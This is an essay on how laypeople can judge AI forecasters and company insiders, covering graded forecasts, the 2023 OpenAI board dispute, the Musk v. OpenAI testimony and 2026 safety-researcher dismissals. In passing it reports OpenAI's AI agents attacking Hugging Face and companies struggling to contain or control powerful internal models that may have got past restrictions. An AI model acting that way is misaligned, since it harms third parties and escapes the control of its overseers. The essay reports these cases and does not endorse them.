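Gary Marcus has published more checkable forecasts than most sceptics. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he sorted his forecasts by how confident he was in them. He was highly confident that AGI would not arrive that year, that AI would replace few if any radiologists and that home robots would remain far from useful. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten difficult tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. All of these forecasts held. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts as correct.

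He deserves credit for the forecast about AGI, because Musk was publicly predicting the opposite. Many of his other forecasts were easier. In more than half of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or errors in AI models' reasoning. That strategy did well in the tournament, where the formula that assumed no change was at least as accurate as the typical expert.

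Marcus was less successful when he predicted a turning point. With medium confidence, he wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. He had already admitted being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. For 2026 he forecast that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

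In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI had still solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks, which is doubtful. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of error-free code from a plain-language description. In January a commenter on jessicata's post thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do this, and models have improved a great deal since then. Someone other than Marcus should judge whether AI has solved the tasks, because he is one of the two people betting on the outcome.

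Claims about what language models can never do have a poor record. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Anyone can now ask a chatbot what happens to the object and get the right answer. LeCun's broader view, that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, could still be correct, but a listener who believed it because of the table example no longer has that reason to believe it.

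In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt set a much harder test when he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that AI would not be able to produce within five years, for $100,000 or less each, number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Litt gave him odds of three to one. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, with more than three years left. Litt is an expert on mathematics and was not arguing about extinction, but he named a result that would change his mind and then changed it, which a layperson should want from any sceptic.

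| Forecast | Made | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | March 2025 | September 2025 | False, though true at Anthropic a year later |
| Musk: AI is smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | False |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | False (74.5%) |
| *AI 2027*: leading company earns $18 billion a year | April 2025 | Late 2025 | True (about $20 billion) |
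| Aschenbrenner: AI can do an AI researcher's job | June 2024 | 2027 | Open |
| Marcus: no AGI | January 2025 | End of 2025 | True |
| Marcus: AI valuations start to fall | January 2025 | End of 2025 | False for OpenAI |
| LeCun: no language model learns that objects move with the table | January 2022 | Never | False |
| Litt: no AI papers worthy of the *Annals* | March 2025 | 2030 | False, conceded in August 2026 |

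People who expect fast progress mostly erred by predicting dates that were too early, while sceptics erred by ruling out things that then happened. Nobody in the table has enough graded forecasts for a fair ranking, and choosing nine different entries would also give a different impression.

### How a scorecard can mislead

The result depends heavily on which forecasts are chosen. jessicata found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in her collection overestimated AI, but pointed out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect striking progress. Someone who collected claims that AI would never do something would probably find that most of them underestimated it. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, and much of the dispute over his record is also about which of his old statements to count.

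Forecasts also vary in difficulty. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half, compared with 94% for Marcus's high-confidence list. The higher score doesn't make Marcus the better forecaster, because the report's forecasts include departures from the status quo, such as a government investing more than $10 billion in a large American AI company. To compare the two fairly, a grader would have to measure each against someone who always predicted no change.

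Vague wording lets a forecaster claim success afterwards. A reader can check for this by asking whether the opposite forecast would have looked just as true. "The lack of reliability will continue to haunt generative AI", from Marcus's list, nearly fails this test. In 2025 AI models became much more reliable at some tasks and still made embarrassing mistakes at others, so people could have defended either that forecast or its opposite. "No system will solve more than four of these ten tasks" passes easily, because counting the solved tasks would show whether it was true.

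Most of the grades also come from people who have a stake in them and some freedom in how they score. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* says that the State of AI team gave itself five out of ten one year, though the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it could have claimed seven or eight. The *AI 2027* forecasters could have averaged their 15 individual forecasts and reported that progress was moving at 75% of the predicted speed, or used the median and reported 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and so they published the less flattering 65%. jessicata marked one of her own forecasts false because she had underestimated language models.

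Readers who can't recheck every grade can still notice whether a grader ever accepts an unwelcome result. It is better still if outsiders do the grading. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* turned Marcus's predictions for 2025 into 12 questions on a public forecasting site, so Marcus doesn't decide whether he was right.

### Forecasting capability and forecasting catastrophe

Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark results would not test most of the argument about extinction. A forecast of catastrophe has to address at least two questions, whether someone will build superhuman AI and whether people would then lose control of it. Nearly all the forecasting questions that have resolved so far are about the first.

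Suppose two experts both think there is a 90% chance of superhuman AI within 20 years. One thinks there is a 50% chance that people would lose control of it and the other thinks there is a 1% chance, so they put the overall risk at 45% and 0.9%. They would make identical forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue, and so earn identical scores. Even after years of results, a listener could not tell from those scores which expert to believe about the danger.

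The numbers in this example are invented, but the tournament had a similar result, with accuracy unrelated to forecasters' views on extinction. The *AI 2027* predictions that have been graded are also about products, money and test scores, because the catastrophe it describes is still in the future.

Warnings about nearer dangers are also hard to grade. In 2025 Miles Brundage wrote that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. jessicata marks this as likely false because there was no strong sign of it. But Brundage was talking about what AI could do, and the capability could have existed without a disaster if nobody tried to cause one or safeguards stopped those who did. OpenAI raised its rating for biological and chemical dangers in the same year.

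Capability forecasts matter for some decisions. If AI is about to automate its own development, governments have less time to prepare, whatever the chance of catastrophe. A sceptic who says there is no hurry because language models can't do research is making a claim about capability, and that claim has become much weaker since 2025.

### Confidence, interest and evasiveness

An ordinary listener looking for the better forecasters would have gained a little by distrusting those who sounded confident. Musk said he was "extremely confident" and was wrong, and LeCun's "never" lasted about a year. But Marcus was just as sure that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and he was right. The superforecasters had the records and careful habits that Tetlock's work recommends, yet they did worse than the experts on AI. Distrusting people who sound certain is sensible when they predict a sudden change or rule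 one out forever, but it would not have picked the winners in the tournament.

Whether experts had a stake in AI was a better guide to the direction of their mistakes. Executives who sell AI gain when people expect rapid progress, and Amodei, Musk and Benioff all made predictions that were too early. Marcus says that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his share price. However, knowing that experts have a stake doesn't show how much to correct their forecasts. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who mostly worked outside the companies, expected only half the revenue that the companies earned. Someone who discounted AI experts in 2022 because their careers depended on AI, and relied on the superforecasters instead, would have been further from the truth. Readers of executives' forecasts would have done well to allow an extra year or two, but not to assume that nothing would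 happen.

Forecasting records barely measure evasiveness, because an expert who avoids dates and numbers leaves nothing to grade. People who commit themselves therefore tend to look worse on scorecards. Amodei's failed forecast looks worse than the silence of an executive who never made one, although Amodei gave the public more information. A listener can still think a bit less of anyone who has strong opinions about the near future but won't give a date or a measurable result.

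People use all these cues to judge experts they don't know, but some of the most useful information in 2026 came from people closer to the work. *AI 2027* changed its forecasts more in response to METR's estimate of the pace of work at one company than to any public benchmark. However, Europa Press reports that Anthropic told investors its own measurements of the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

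## What insiders reported about the leaders of AI companies

Local discrimination depends on people who have watched a leader at work. The public knows more about what such people saw at OpenAI than at other AI companies, because several have testified under oath about Sam Altman.

### The board's accusation

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

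They were in a very good position to judge this charge, since they were the people Altman was supposed to be candid with. The three outsiders also owned no shares in OpenAI. But the public had only their word for it, and within days almost everyone else at the company seemed to oppose them. By Monday night, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever signed it too. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

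### 747 signatures

Hardly any of the 747 employees who signed in support of Altman had seen what he told the board. If employees were equally likely to sign whether or not he had misled the directors, their signatures were not evidence either way on that question (a likelihood ratio of 1), however many there were. Anyone who judged by counting insiders would still have sided with Altman.

OpenAI's employees had other reasons to sign. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the lead investor was pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected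 no sale or a lower price. Microsoft had also promised jobs to everyone who left, so employees risked little by threatening to resign.

Many employees may also have sincerely believed that the directors had handled the dismissal badly. They had firsthand knowledge of how it was handled, because they had watched the board fail to explain itself.

Sutskever later testified that he had supported Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, which is different from deciding that the accusation was false. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave a similar reason for backing Altman, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Outsiders in 2023 could see which side each of them took but didn't know their reasons. Sutskever's change of side looked like a retraction, and he wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, as Fortune (2023)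 reported.

### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to a summary published by OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, as their announcement had said, and not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

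The firm also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The original announcement had described "a deliberative review process", so the directors had themselves given the public too favourable an account of how they reached their decision.

WilmerHale decided that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The published summary doesn't state whether he misled the directors, and he could have done so without the firm thinking that they had to dismiss him. Many people nevertheless took the decision as an acquittal. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't see how the firm judged any particular incident.

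The new board unanimously declared Altman the right leader. Its members included D'Angelo, who had helped dismiss Altman four months earlier and had seen much the same evidence as Toner. He is the best example of someone equally close who ended up supporting Altman. The vote doesn't show whether he had decided that Altman was honest after all or that the company needed him anyway.

### What Toner said the board didn't know

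In May 2024, Toner told a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright, according to Fortune (2024). For example, she said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to PYMNTS, she also said that Altman did not disclose his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund and several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

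These claims are much more useful to a stranger than the phrase "not consistently candid". A single email from Altman to the directors announcing ChatGPT would have refuted the claim about Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* checks her account claim by claim and finds that Altman appears to accept that claim. A March 2024 filing with the US securities regulator recorded that he had given up ownership of the start-up fund. This confirms that he had owned it, but not what he had told the board.

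Neither example proves that Altman meant to deceive anyone. Hardly anybody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become famous, so he may have thought the launch too minor to mention. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, because directors who believe a review has happened have no reason to ask for one.

OpenAI responded through its chairman, Bret Taylor, who said WilmerHale had found that the board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security. His statement addressed why the directors acted. Toner had said that Altman gave them false information, which could be true whatever their reason for firing him. A reader could easily miss this difference, like the listeners in Rogers and Norton's experiments.

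### Sutskever's 52 pages

The fullest account of the evidence came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had written a 52-page memo in 2023 at the request of the three outside directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

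Much of Sutskever's memo was about things he hadn't seen, although he had co-founded the company and worked with Altman for years. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the investment company Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, is an old supporter of Altman's but had firsthand knowledge of his departure. Graham said in 2024 that Y Combinator had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between the two jobs.

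OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about other people whom the memo named as witnesses. He had not checked the relevant stories with any of them, and said that it hadn't occurred to him. He had also considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Someone who has already made up his mind and collects evidence mainly from a colleague who agrees with him will probably find what he expects.

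Sutskever did describe one incident from his own experience. He said that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Only a close observer could notice this kind of inconsistency. It could have an innocent explanation, such as Altman telling people what they wanted to hear without planning to deceive them, but that would also be a reason to distrust his assurances.

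When asked about relying on Murati, Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not withdraw the accusation. He said secondhand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation", but the board had not investigated much further. He thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

His interests make the testimony more credible. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so testimony that damaged its chief executive could have cost him money. He had also started a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, which might benefit if OpenAI did badly, but he could have helped it more by vouching for the whole memo than by admitting how little he had checked.

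### Musk v. OpenAI

One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews risky releases. Sutskever admitted that he had not known the facts himself, but Murati described what appears to be the same episode in a recorded deposition played at the trial in May 2026. She said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

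This is the strongest evidence in the dispute. Murati heard what Altman said, checked it with Kwon, whom he had cited, and repeated her account under penalty of perjury. Her account also concerns a safety procedure. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon. Murati now runs a competing company, but she has less reason to invent the story because Kwon could contradict her.

Toner testified too, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She told the court that there had been no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The article also reports that Altman said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, and that he described himself with the phrase quoted in its title.

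On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone (Fortune, 2026). The case ended before the jurors could consider whether the founders had broken their promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict is therefore not evidence about whether Altman was candid with his colleagues.

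| Accusation against Altman | Who saw it firsthand | What later evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| He wrongly said that lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati | She checked with Kwon, whose account differed |
| He told two senior researchers conflicting things | Sutskever | Altman denies that he was dishonest |
| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Toner | Altman appears to accept this |
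| He did not disclose his role in the start-up fund | Toner | A filing confirms that he had owned it |
| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar behaviour | Nobody who testified to it | Graham denies it |

The witnesses were not fully independent. Toner said that the board began to consider dismissing Altman when Sutskever confided in her, and Sutskever had relied on Murati. If Murati was mistaken, she could have misled them both. But each of the three also described different incidents from their own experience, and all three complained that Altman didn't tell people what they needed to know. A listener therefore has good reason to want documents before accepting Altman's word on what happens inside OpenAI.

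The trial also produced evidence about Musk. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. As the defendant, Altman had a strong motive to make Musk look bad. Sutskever, who had accused Altman of lying, had less reason to protect Altman, and he testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers drew attention to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the energy company Helion.

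The trial gave reasons to doubt whether either man could be trusted with powerful AI. Sutskever had said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be good at handling power, and that picking that person would be like "choosing between different politicians".

### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI in 2026

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they were accused of sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

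The three denied it in a public letter to several of the company's oversight bodies. Korbak wrote that his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the testing organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

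OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a breach of trust and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what the researchers had disclosed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers know what they sent and what their managers told them, OpenAI knows what its investigators found, and METR presumably knows what it received. Both sides could be partly right, since employees can break a confidentiality rule because they think safety requires it. This case is much less settled than the one about Altman and the safety review. An outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and any permission the researchers had.

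Paul Christiano, as a director of OpenAI, could ask for the messages. He also sits on its safety committee, one of the bodies to which the three addressed their letter. If he and his colleagues examine the messages and explain their decision in detail, the public will have better evidence than two competing statements. If they only express confidence in the management, the public will be in the same position as after the WilmerHale summary.

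The letter also warned that the dismissals had left staff "afraid to speak" in ways that used to be integral to the work. The three researchers had left by then, so the colleagues who remained are better able to judge whether this is true. If they are afraid to speak, though, they are unlikely to confirm it by name.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson would know whether managers changed or delayed his reports, and a specific example of that would be strong evidence. "Broken" is too general for an outsider to check. It shows that someone who worked closely with the reports no longer wanted to, but a person who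 had a bad relationship with a manager could use the same word.

### A promise that Anthropic changed

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace.

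Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic published both policies. The complaints about Altman, by contrast, concern things he allegedly kept from people who were entitled to know them. Anthropic's openness makes the change poor evidence of dishonesty, but it is better evidence of how far such promises can be relied on. The competition that Anthropic gave as its reason was easy to foresee in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters most when other companies don't pause. An insider could add whether executives still expected to honour the promise while they were using it to recruit staff and reassure politicians.

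Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that September. His resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. He objected to the companies building something this dangerous at all. Both had more or less admitted they were doing this, so he wasn't mainly reporting a hidden fact.

Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic at the same time, backed him in public and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Although the two had similar fears, only Hubinger has stayed at the company, perhaps because he thinks he can do more good there or because he trusts the management more. Their agreement is convincing evidence that people at Anthropic take the danger seriously. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence is even stronger insider testimony, because he runs the team that would be expected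 to have one.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

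Pearl, Pinker and Tegmark have never worked at Anthropic, so they were relying on its public record and on what others had said about it. Their accusation may be fair, but outsiders can compare the company's warnings with its conduct themselves, and people who have all read the same policy are not independent witnesses. Anthropic's February reply, that stopping alone would make things worse, applies here too. If that is right, racing while warning is consistent, even if it is also convenient. Whether it is right depends on what competitors and governments would do, and Anthropic's employees have no special knowledge of that.

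Six days later, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) drew on people inside both companies to report that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It added that both companies had struggled in internal tests to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

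These employees may have seen a model get past its restrictions, and the companies could release the test records to confirm or correct their account. Readers can't tell how many employees "many" refers to, or whether those who talked to Axios were typical. The companies' replies are also informative. OpenAI and Anthropic both talked about slowing down, and a company that was sure its staff were wrong would probably have said so.

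### Few accounts from Google DeepMind

Far fewer insiders have publicly questioned the honesty of Google DeepMind's leaders. The best-known complaint is about policy. In 2024 nearly 200 employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, which they said went against Google's own AI principles. *Time* reported on the letter that August. The signers knew how staff had understood those principles, but they did not allege in the letter that executives had lied to a board or hidden a failed safety test.

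DeepMind's leaders may have behaved better, but the company has also had fewer occasions for such accounts to come out. It belongs to a large public company, so it has no nonprofit board that could dismiss its chief executive and then have to explain why. No co-founder has taken its leaders to trial over their promises, as Musk did with OpenAI's for three weeks. Without his lawsuit, the public would probably never have read Sutskever's deposition, and Altman's record would look considerably cleaner. The lack of complaints is therefore only weak evidence that DeepMind's leaders behaved better.

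### How companies can keep people quiet

Until 2024, it was risky for OpenAI employees to criticise the company. People who left had to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In one document published by Vox, OpenAI warned a departing employee that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", the occasional sales at which employees of a private company can turn their shares into money. Exclusion from these sales could make his shares practically worthless to him even if he kept them.

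Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He was prepared to give up all his shares to be able to speak, though they were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, according to *The New York Times*.

That May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known its documents threatened to. Vox then found his signature on 2023 company papers that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The signature doesn't prove his statement was false, since a chief executive may sign papers he hasn't read carefully. But it shows why documents matter in judging an insider dispute, because Kokotajlo's description of the threat couldn't connect it to Altman without them. OpenAI soon dropped the threat and released most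 former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

In June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they worried about weren't illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed.

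California turned part of this into law with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, for instance by ignoring the safety framework it must publish. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and pass reports to their directors but not to any executive the report accuses, which is similar to what Sutskever tried to achieve with disappearing email.

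SB 53's protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a programmer who comes across a falsified test might not qualify. It applies to reports made to California's attorney general, the federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to reports made to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Even if the three researchers' account is entirely correct, SB 53 would not protect what they told METR, although other laws might.

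It also fits some of the accusations against Altman better than others. If an executive today falsely claimed that a model could skip a review required by the company's published framework, a safety employee could report it with legal protection. An executive who gives two colleagues conflicting accounts of how he will run the company has probably broken no law, and the law doesn't protect anyone who complains about it. Yet a board judging its chief executive's honesty would want to know about both.

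Collins and colleagues class whistle-blowing as local discrimination, but point out that the whistle-blower can be an outsider or an employee, and that experts may have to decide how much a revelation matters. Their example is "Climategate", in which strangers published stolen emails between climate scientists. Many people thought the emails exposed a fraud, but Collins and colleagues think the affair mainly showed how poorly the public understands science. An account of an AI model escaping its restrictions could cause similar confusion, making the escape seem more or less serious than it was. A witness can describe the escape truthfully without knowing whether it was a serious failure or a test designed to provoke one.

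### What silence is worth

Very few employees of AI companies speak publicly about their leaders. People often find this silence reassuring, but how much it should reassure them depends on how many employees would know about a problem and how free they are to talk.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hypothetical company is hiding a broken promise. If it is, each employee who knows about it has either a 5% or a 1% chance of going public within a year, independently of the others. If it isn't, nobody makes an accusation.

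| Employees who would know | Chance that each speaks | Chance that all stay silent | Chance of a broken promise, after a year's silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 37% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 47% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 27% |

A year of silence practically rules out a broken promise if a hundred people would know about it and can speak fairly freely, but it is almost no evidence against one if only ten would know and they could lose their shares under an agreement for speaking. A handful of people could keep Altman's conversations with his directors and a few executives secret, and most of the details took between six months and two and a half years to come out.

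An honest company therefore has its own reason not to threaten its employees, because nobody can take comfort from the silence of people who aren't allowed to speak. The example's assumption of independence is also too optimistic, since a well-publicised dismissal can frighten every remaining employee at once. If the three researchers are right about the mood at OpenAI, outsiders can learn less from its staff's silence now than they could in September.

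### Grievances, loyalty and shares

People who accuse a former employer often have a grievance. Toner lost her seat on the board. Dario and Daniela Amodei criticised Altman after leaving OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reports, and they now run Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Toner's opponents say that she favoured Anthropic. According to Sutskever, on the weekend after Altman's dismissal the directors discussed merging the two companies. He remembered Toner as the most supportive of the idea and said he was very unhappy about it himself.

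An insider's grievance is a reason to check their story, and factual claims are easier to check than judgments. The accuser's motives should therefore count for more when an accusation relies more on judgment. Toner's claim that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter is true or false regardless of what she thought of Anthropic. Her opinion that Altman resisted oversight depends on her standards, and a director who liked him might have described the same conduct as impatience.

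Loyalty and company shares bias a leader's defenders, just as grudges bias critics. An employee whose savings depend on the company's valuation loses money if the public distrusts its chief executive, and old colleagues are reluctant to call him a liar. These motives are less noticeable than a dismissed researcher's anger because they mostly keep people quiet. At OpenAI in 2023, far more people had these motives than had a grudge.

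The most useful witnesses are those whose evidence goes against their own interests or their side, which an ordinary reader can recognise without having met them. Sutskever, a shareholder, confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman, the chief executive, of lying. He also weakened his own earlier case by conceding that he had not checked much of it. Murati supported Altman's return but testified that he had misinformed her about a safety review.

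### Promises and forecasts

Insiders are best placed to answer questions about what a leader said and did, such as whether the model went through the review, whether the directors knew about the launch, or whether the company intended to keep its promise to pause. Murati could answer a question like this without a theory about the future of AI because she had been part of the conversation.

Insiders do worse at predicting, even about their own companies. Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since it began, and he expected its employees not to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale found that the other directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company either. Because these insiders misjudged how 770 colleagues would react over the following weekend, their closeness to the company is a poor guarantee that their predictions about the next decade are right.

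Technical forecasts are even further from what these insiders witnessed. Murati told colleagues in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Sutskever didn't want him to have "the finger on the button", according to the journalist Karen Hao. Both were judging Altman's character and took it for granted that AGI was coming. Even if he lied to every director, AGI could still arrive when he predicts. Kokotajlo gave up a great deal to speak freely about OpenAI, which makes him a credible witness to what he saw there, but he has since changed his own forecasts by years, both earlier and later.

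Inside information about the present can improve forecasts of AI progress and its dangers. An employee may know that a company's best model is much more capable than anything the public has used, or that the company's safety team has failed to control that model. But the employee still has to guess what happens next, and experts with the same information disagree about that.

A senator questioning someone who has resigned from an AI company could usefully ask which safety test the company skipped, who decided to skip it, whether the witness was in the room, and who else was there, instead of asking how likely AI is to kill everyone.

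## What close colleagues know about safety researchers and sceptics

Colleagues of safety researchers and sceptics can see how they reason, how they treat critics and whether they admit mistakes, and in a few cases colleagues have published what they saw. They usually can't judge them on whether they mislead a board or skip safety reviews, because most safety researchers and sceptics aren't in a position to do either.

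### The argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and developed many of the original arguments that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. In April 2022 he published an essay, known as "Death with Dignity", that treated human extinction as practically certain. That June, Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel had noticed that the essay caused a great stir although it contained hardly any new arguments, and he concluded that many readers were taking Yudkowsky's word for it.

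Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and gave six examples. Garfinkel was not a sceptic himself. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, which he called extremely high.

| When | Garfinkel's example | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result | He was about 20, and he later disowned his early writing |
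| 2001 | He expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | He called this "only a guess" at the time |
| 2008 | He expected a small team with little computing power to make the decisive breakthrough | He was right that AI would matter sooner than most people thought |
| Early 2010s | He treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive | Some researchers still find those arguments strong |
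| 2016 | He relied on theorems about consistent preferences | He may have meant something more modest |
| Up to 2022 | He had not acknowledged his mixed record | He had written at length about his early mistakes |

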